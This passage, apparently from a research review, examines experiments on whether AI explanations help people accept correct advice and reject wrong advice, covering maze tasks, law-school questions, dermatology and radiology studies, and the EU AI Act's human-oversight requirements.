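Baer and colleagues tested how much such differences matter to readers. In their experiment, 200 people used highlighted sections of a graph to predict how a simulated AI would classify it. The highlights overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part the AI had actually used. People's predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and going from 70% to 55% made no further difference. Participants had no advice to follow or override, so the experiment did not directly test whether people reject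 correct advice. It suggests that when people can't rely on their own knowledge, an explanation can be measurably unfaithful without readers reacting to it.

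## When an explanation lets people check the advice

People can react to a flaw in an explanation only if they can detect it. The highlighted graphs used by Baer and colleagues gave readers little basis for spotting flaws. On some other tasks, readers can check what an explanation says, and explanations have helped them catch an AI's errors. Averaging results over many tasks can easily hide these successes.

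### Pooled results

In 2022, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but they found no effect on performance from adding explanations to the AI's predictions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the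 work.

Newer evidence is slightly more favourable. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analysed data from 4,589 participants and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance slightly. But studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Compared with working alone, people improved more with AI help in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or in how good the AI was. The larger improvement could also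 come just from people following a good AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

An average effect near zero can also hide large effects on a minority of tasks. If explanations raised accuracy by ten percentage points on one task in six and did nothing on the others, the average gain would be 1.7 points, which a meta-analysis could easily fail to detect. The results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 varied far more than chance would produce. They suspected that the effect of an explanation depended on other features of the experiments, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same data and argues that the pessimistic average does not account for what people can learn.

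Explanations could often improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on deceptive texts and one on whether texts were positive or negative. Explanations that helped people use the information in the texts could have raised accuracy over the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% in the first experiment and 15% in the second. On this estimate, explanations can do the most good by helping people judge the case itself.

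### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh whether to check an AI's advice, often without noticing. They can accept the advice, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets errors through. On this account, people accept wrong advice less often when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, and when a right answer is worth the effort of checking.

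A simple formula shows how the reward matters. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, a right answer earns the reviewer v, and checking always turns a wrong answer into a right one. Checking then pays off if

(1 − p)v > c,

where c is what the effort of checking is worth to the reviewer. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking brings in an average of 10 cents per case. If a right answer earns one cent, checking brings in a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. With a 50-cent reward and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 2.5 cents. An organisation may lose far more from an error than its reviewer does, so a reviewer's sensible choice can be a bad one for the organisation.

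Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people and a simulated AI that solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, but only one could be reached from the start. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). The usual explanation was a coloured line from the start to the chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

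In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with the line. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Adding the line made no detectable difference on small or medium mazes. On large mazes, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and, in an unplanned analysis, made them more accurate. This fits the account, because people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a line through it. But the researchers had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes, which they did not find.

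The second experiment made checking harder by giving another 170 people the route in words, such as "left, up, right". The words described the whole path, but readers had to trace it through the maze step by step. On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line. In another unplanned analysis, the written routes were no better than advice alone at any maze size.

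The researchers then made mistakes easier to see. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall. For 15 others, it turned blue from that point on, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. That result covers only 45 decisions, because each person saw three wrong answers. The researchers also compared these two groups with participants from the earlier experiments, not with people randomly assigned at the same time.

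In a fourth experiment, which used large mazes, 114 people earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, and the line again reduced these errors.

The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which each person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for the line on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for the line than for the written route.

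These experiments are a strong test of the account because the researchers varied effort and reward directly. They are also close to a best case for explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, such as a line through a wall. GPT-4o's reasons for predicting that a student will pass contain no comparable fault. The blue line is even less realistic, since software that could mark where its own path became impossible could also have rejected that path.

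The account is harder to test on earlier studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to help in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were too easy to judge and the explanations of law-school questions were too hard to use. Both suggestions are plausible, but almost any failure can be attributed to an easy task or a difficult explanation if nobody measured beforehand how much effort each required.

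### Explanations that settle the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Making the explanation shorter or clearer will not help if a careful reader still can't tell from it whether the AI was right.

Mazes are again the simplest example. Finding a path to an exit can take a long search, but checking a proposed path only requires following it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

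Even in a maze, an explanation may settle only part of the question. If the AI says that an exit can be reached and draws a valid path, it is right. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the exit may still be reachable by another path. A path to one exit also proves very little if someone wants to know which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could then compare them.

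Two explanations can have the same format even though only one lets the reader check the advice. Fok and Weld compare two texts with highlighted passages. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says Ulm, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. In the second, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader would have to read beyond the highlights to find that out.

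If people could recognise every correct answer and solved the remaining cases themselves, their accuracy would be

A = p + (1 − p)h,

where h is how often they are right by themselves on the cases the AI gets wrong. Even a poor AI would then be useful. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises the accuracy of a person who is right half the time from 50% to 55%. With the accuracies from the maze experiments, the formula gives about 97%, compared with 80% for the AI and 83.5% for people alone. This assumes that people do as well on the mazes the AI gets wrong as on the others.

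Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. An AI might find an answer by a shortcut and then produce a separate justification. If the justification is sound and the reader can check it, the reader knows the answer is right, even though the justification does not describe how the AI got there. A complete list of a large model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a reviewer deciding one case. Faithful explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults in a model, or to people who want to learn over time when the model is reliable.

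To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's advice in five of them, including mazes and trivia questions. In all five, people who received advice with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and it was unclear whether the explanations had helped in those three, because people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

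This striking pattern depends on how Fok and Weld classified the tasks, which they did when the results were already public. Someone who knows that an explanation helped may find it easier to see how it allowed verification. Their test also measures whether people with explained advice beat both people alone and the AI alone, which doesn't show how much the explanation added to the advice.

Many important decisions can't be checked this way. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records, one who repays and one who defaults. No explanation based on those records can show which applicant will repay. The same problem affects predictions of rearrest, and probably also the predictions of students' grades and census incomes that Marusich and colleagues used.

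On such tasks, following wrong advice can be sensible. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person is sensible to follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would therefore judge reliance by whether the person follows whichever of the two is expected to do better, given what the person knows at the time.

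An explanation can expose a serious fault in an AI's reasoning without showing whether its answer is right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch, and the AI has saved no time.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues report three experiments with students. Two used visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, where the solver picks the missing figure in a grid from eight options. Language-model explanations did not improve accuracy on these puzzles, but they helped a great deal in the third experiment, which used logic questions from the American law-school admission test.

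In the first experiment, 27 people each answered a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing each one. The explanation was either text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected a specialised vision model. The table combines the results for both kinds of explanation.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
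|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate but no more confident after seeing the AI's answer, then more confident but no more accurate after reading its explanation. Cohen and colleagues also looked at the 206 decisions in which a person's first answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could be due to chance. The explanations showed no sign of helping people tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. The design may understate the effect of explanations, because people had already answered twice before they saw one.

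In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each attempted ten puzzles. One group had no AI and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups received AI advice that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. They were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, with no significant differences between them. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

In this experiment, as mentioned earlier, people recovered from more of the AI's errors when they saw its probability for each option than when they saw a language-model explanation, but the difference fell just short of significance. The groups were small. The explanations also came from Claude, while the probabilities came from the vision model, and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Some of the gap may therefore come from the puzzles or from the kinds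 of mistake each model made.

Cohen and colleagues also used the probabilities to calculate how well a *selective-automation* policy would have done. The policy accepted the AI's answer if the AI's first choice was more than ten percentage points more probable than its second. Otherwise it kept the person's answer. In the group that had seen the probabilities, this would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The share of correct advice followed would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, while recovery would have fallen much less, from 37.5% to 31.2%.

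The researchers set the ten-point threshold before looking at people's performance, which makes the result more credible. But they calculated the result from 20 people's answers to ten puzzles and never tried the policy on a new group. People might also behave differently if they knew the system would sometimes decide without them.

In the third experiment, 80 people, again in groups of 20, answered ten law-school questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose difficult questions, six that the model had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly.

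| | Correct advice followed | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to beat the model's own 60%. They scored 24 points higher than people who saw only the model's answers, with 16 points coming from following more correct answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. They were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, since simply following the model more often would have led them to correct fewer of its errors. They still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

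The result for recovery is less certain than the result for accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both, which suggests a copying error. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well the participants would have done alone.

The law-school result complicates Fok and Weld's list, which counts written justifications for answers to such questions among the explanations that do not allow verification. That entry came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which also supplied the expert explanations in the table. Those explanations raised accuracy by only seven points over advice alone. The model's explanations raised it far more on the same questions, so the task alone can't determine whether an explanation is useful.

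One possible reason is that the model discussed the alternatives. The researchers had asked it for a sentence or two about each of the four options and did not edit its comments. If participants saw all four comments, they could compare the case for the model's choice with the case for each of the other three. The experiment did not test this, because the two kinds of explanation also differed in wording and content.

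Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation matters too. A law-school question is an argument in words, so readers can check a written explanation against the text. With a visual puzzle, readers have to translate the written explanation back into shapes and positions. The models' probabilities also differed in usefulness. The vision model often spread its probabilities over several options, while ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

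These reasons can't be separated, because the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities all changed between the puzzles and the law-school questions. The participants were science and engineering students, who may be unusually willing to work through a logical argument.

### Highlighted features and similar cases

Explanations that show similar cases might make an AI's errors easier to spot than explanations that show which features mattered. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds in a study of 26 people who reasoned aloud. Half of them judged from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The others read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

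Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right on ten of them. For eight cases, participants saw the weight of each feature. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

| | No AI | Feature weights | Similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
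| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People shown similar cases did better than they had alone and better than the AI. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). When the AI was wrong, people shown feature weights did worse than they had alone, while people shown similar cases did about as well as they had alone.

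The true answers seem to have been an important part of this. The AI had been wrong about both similar cases 23 times, and each time it was wrong about the new case too. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. When the AI was wrong about the new case but had been right about both similar ones, people were right only nine times out of 33. They evidently judged the AI's reliability by its record on similar cases, which helped them catch its errors when that record was bad but made them more likely to miss errors when it was good.

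Similar cases also gave people new ideas about what to look for. One participant rejected the AI's answer "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of prestigious art venues as two similar biographies, both of professors. Feature highlights could interfere with this thinking. One person complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another skimmed the colours instead of reading the text.

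Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory, which is right with only 13 people per task. They had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so some of the harm they found with feature weights may have come from the advice itself. Nearly three quarters of the participants used machine learning often or considered themselves experts, and thinking aloud probably made them study the explanations more carefully than usual.

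Casolin and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 274 people, and similar cases did not have the same advantage. Participants identified birds from photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. The advice was right for seven of the 12 birds. The explanations were highlights on the photograph, two similar photographs from the training data, or similar photographs with highlights. The table shows how often people switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance), using Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

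| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 |

No explanation was significantly better than advice alone on any measure. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlights, accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only highlights. But they also gave up their own right answers more often than people who saw advice alone. The photographs seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

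A likely reason for the different results is that Casolin and colleagues left out the labels. Their participants saw two similar birds but not their species or whether the AI had identified them correctly. When an AI mistakes one species for another, the photographs it rates as most similar may well show the wrong species, and their resemblance to the bird being identified makes the mistake look reasonable. Labels showing that the AI had misidentified similar birds before could have alerted participants to the mistake. The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so this explanation needs a direct test.

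A second part of the bird experiment asked people to guess the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs matched its answer, people shown those photographs guessed that answer about 34 percentage points more often than people shown highlights. They could tell which bird the AI had chosen, but similar photographs had not made people any better at rejecting its wrong answers.

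## How expertise and the order of presentation change the effect

A keen birdwatcher would probably have made better use of those similar photographs than a novice, who would see that the birds look alike but not how the species differ. Expertise should therefore make explanations safer. Xu and colleagues tested this idea in the dermatology study that supplied the break-even calculation for melanoma. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures as the preprint.

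### Lay people, physicians and students

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma or harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, looked at photographs of conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease and typed their three most likely diagnoses. A group of 320 medical students did the same task. Everyone judged 12 images. The AI was right on 83% of the lay people's images and about 79% of the physicians'.

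The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the advice and a confidence score. The others explained the diagnosis with a heatmap, three similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a short text from the language model GPT-4V.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of two orders, and both groups diagnosed each image twice. In the person-first order, participants diagnosed the image alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the advice with the image and answered, then answered again after the advice disappeared.

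A separate classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V received each image with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and instructions to explain the diagnosis briefly and list only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanations were arguments for the diagnosis, not accounts of the classifier's reasoning.

### Lay readers and the dermatologists' ratings

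Three dermatologists rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness and informativeness. An explanation counted as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. The dermatologists agreed with each other only moderately, but their ratings make it possible to compare experts' opinions of an explanation with its effect on readers who lack their knowledge.

The table shows how text explanations changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the two visual explanations. Each comparison is within the same quality group.

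| | Text compared with heatmaps | Text compared with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, high quality | −0.6 | +3.6 |
| AI right, low quality | +11.3 | +9.3 |
| AI wrong, high quality | −12.0 | −5.1 |
| AI wrong, low quality | −4.6 | +1.0 |

Only the two differences in the second row and the 12-point loss were statistically significant. When the AI was right, poor text was more persuasive to lay people than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images. Good text did more harm than good heatmaps when the AI was wrong. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can still get a high rating because its information about the image may be accurate and relevant.

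Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, goes further and reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's statistical model gives this some support. Its coefficients imply that low-quality text raised accuracy by about 10 points more than high-quality text when the AI was right, and that both lowered accuracy by similarly large amounts when the AI was wrong.

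But the preprint does not report a direct test of low-quality against high-quality text, and a low rating could mean that a text was incorrect rather than vague. The two groups of texts also came with different images. If the poor texts accompanied images that lay people found harder, correct advice had more room to help. The safer conclusion is that lay people did not discount text that dermatologists considered poor.

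One reason may be that the text relied on the only medical knowledge the participants had. Before the task, the researchers taught them a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours, and they told GPT-4V to follow the same checklist. When the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, the text read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A participant who compared this with the photograph and the checklist could easily have agreed, whereas a dermatologist would also know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical.

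Participants also rated whether the explanations were satisfying and helped with the final decision. They gave these ratings once, after all 12 images, so the ratings can't show whether they preferred the explanations that dermatologists rated highly. Physicians who gave higher ratings were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.27).

When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well with text than with the other displays. Zewe and DHInsights both describe this as people becoming more confident in wrong answers. That may be true, but average confidence across all images rose by the same 1.9 points with text as with bare advice. The measure of how well confidence matched accuracy is also rough, because each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses.

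### How far physicians resisted wrong advice

The physicians' task was much harder. Without help, they listed the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each display added.

| | First-listed diagnosis | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Bare advice with a confidence score | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
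| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Text explanations gave physicians no detectable advantage, but the results don't show that physicians do best without explanations. Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best" with only the AI's prediction, and the prediction alone did produce the largest gain in the first column. However, its eight-point lead over text was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 21-point disadvantage for text to a 4-point advantage. When any of the three diagnoses counts, heatmaps produced the largest gain.

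Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display, and none of the changes was significant. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. Accuracy also stayed the same when a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though this was a false acceptance. We therefore can't tell from stable accuracy how often physicians followed wrong advice.

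The physicians' scores show that they often failed to follow correct advice. The AI was right about four fifths of the time, but the first diagnosis physicians listed with its help was right only about a third of the time. Even if every correct first diagnosis came from following the AI, physicians put its diagnosis first in at most about 40% of the cases it got right. One of their three listed diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so many physicians seem to have added the AI's answer lower on their list.

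That caution may be reasonable for a physician who has only a photograph and can't examine or question the patient. But it makes the physicians' resistance to wrong advice less impressive, because that resistance may partly reflect a reluctance to put any AI diagnosis first.

The text may have helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.49 among physicians who saw it, compared with 0.08 among those without AI help. The difference was significant, and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. The reported p-value implies that the higher figure comes from only about 26 physicians, so the true correlation is very uncertain.

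### What the medical students add

Comparing the lay people with the physicians can't isolate the effect of expertise because their tasks differed. The lay people chose between two answers and were right 70% of the time unaided, while the physicians typed diagnoses and were right 11.5% of the time. The students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians.

Xu and colleagues compared the share of people in each group who were "deferential", meaning they gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

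This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure combines the ability to reject the AI's wrong answer with the ability to find the right one. When people type their diagnosis, someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer but gives a different wrong answer still counts as deferential. A physician who knows more is more likely to diagnose a difficult image correctly and so not be counted as deferential. The comparison therefore shows that physicians were more often right when the AI was wrong, which matters in practice, but it doesn't necessarily show that they were less inclined to follow the AI.

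Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article on the study, says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The preprint's figures show a less consistent pattern. People with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were deferential 16 points less often than those with one to three years. People with five to 10 years and those with more than 20 differed from that same group by only about four and three points, and neither difference was significant.

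Some of the protection may come from habits of thought. Participants in the second experiment also answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. People who did better on these puzzles were less likely to be deferential, even after adjusting for medical knowledge.

A widely repeated finding, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled, rests on the same measure. Before seeing the advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. Part of that gap comes from the definition, since a less skilled person is less likely to get an image right when the AI gets it wrong. The deferential group also gained more from the AI, about nine points compared with four. The AI was right on 10 of 12 images, so following it was a good strategy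 for people who were right on about eight on their own.

### Experts who followed wrong advice

Other experiments show that experts can lose a great deal of accuracy when they start with more of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

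Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only 45.5% when the suggestions were wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped considerably, but wrong advice seems to have misled even the most experienced group on many images. The experiment tested advice, not explanations, and its run of 10 correct suggestions followed by frequent errors is harsher than what most real systems would produce.

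Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of an explanation changes how experts respond. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis, or as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each.

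| | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Gain over no help (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% | 2.5 |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than every other group. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better at spotting errors in the model's reasoning. That is a plausible reason for the advantage over the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw a single diagnosis.

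Part of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, but disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. That restriction left fewer cases and excluded those where the advice might have mattered most.

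The ranked list is the clearest example of experts following wrong advice. Like physicians' normal reasoning, it includes several possible diagnoses, and the researchers had thought it might discourage physicians from settling on one too early. They suggest that a list of five instead looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. But the lists also had different errors from the other formats, so there may be other causes.

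Explanations have slightly improved specialists' accuracy in dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explained advice and 79.9% with plain advice (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Unlike the physicians studied by Xu and colleagues, these specialists were already accurate at the task and still benefited from the explanations.

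Specialists may also have less to gain from AI help in general. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the benefit, and asking the models for step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Answering before or after the AI

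A physician who already has a diagnosis in mind can use an explanation to test it. If the AI answers first, its explanation may influence what the physician looks for. Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, having it answer first led to worse results for both lay people and physicians.

The detailed results are weaker than that summary suggests. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 7 to 10 points higher in all four displays when the AI came first. None of these differences was significant on its own, but chance is a less likely explanation because four separate groups agree. Among physicians, the order made no difference with bare advice. With language-model text, deference was 12 points higher after adjustment when the AI came first, but the confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower to 29 points higher. Columbia DBMI describes the effect on physicians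 as "particularly strong", which these figures can't establish.

Order made no detectable difference to final accuracy overall. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first, while physicians who answered first were 2 points less accurate. Neither difference was close to significant. One order could still have lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, because a small gain on the far more numerous cases where the AI was correct could offset the loss.

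Hiding the AI's advice and asking people to reconsider barely changed their accuracy. In the AI-first groups, accuracy changed between the two answers by only 0.2 points for lay people and about 2 points for physicians, and neither change was significant. People who have seen the advice evidently don't answer as they would have if they had never seen it.

A trial with a more accurate AI had different results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use it from the start, while others first answered alone and then received the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

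Physicians who used the AI first scored 85%, and those who used it second scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored nearly 90%, and physicians without it scored 75%, so being more strongly influenced by the AI would usually have helped. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when such an AI is wrong.

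Physicians who answered first still benefited from seeing the AI's analysis afterward. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But answering first also caused an unexpected problem, because physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's analysis, despite instructions to assess the case independently first. An analysis influenced by a physician's answer is less likely to catch errors in that answer.

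*Beyond AI advice* tests a method in which a person and an AI each assess a case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this method did better than giving people explained advice, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI more often than people do when they receive its advice directly. The method needs a second person for every disagreement, which may be hard to arrange in a busy clinic.

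## Designing and testing human oversight

The EU's AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, which might pick a face out of a crowd, before an organisation can act on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

### What the rules assume

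For other high-risk systems, the Act sets no number of reviewers and instead describes what they must be able to do. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges the provider of a system to enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
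- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The list covers false acceptance, which it calls automation bias, but not false rejection. A provider could enable everything on it, and reviewers' overrides could still introduce more errors than they fix, as they did when people judged used cars. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't help a reviewer identify wrong answers. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that the duty to make people aware of the bias is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where it is used.

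Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for testing whether oversight works.

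The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also doubts that explanations improve oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among mistaken assumptions. The EDPS argues that explanations mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when it can't handle a particular case, which is when a reviewer matters most. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look sound.

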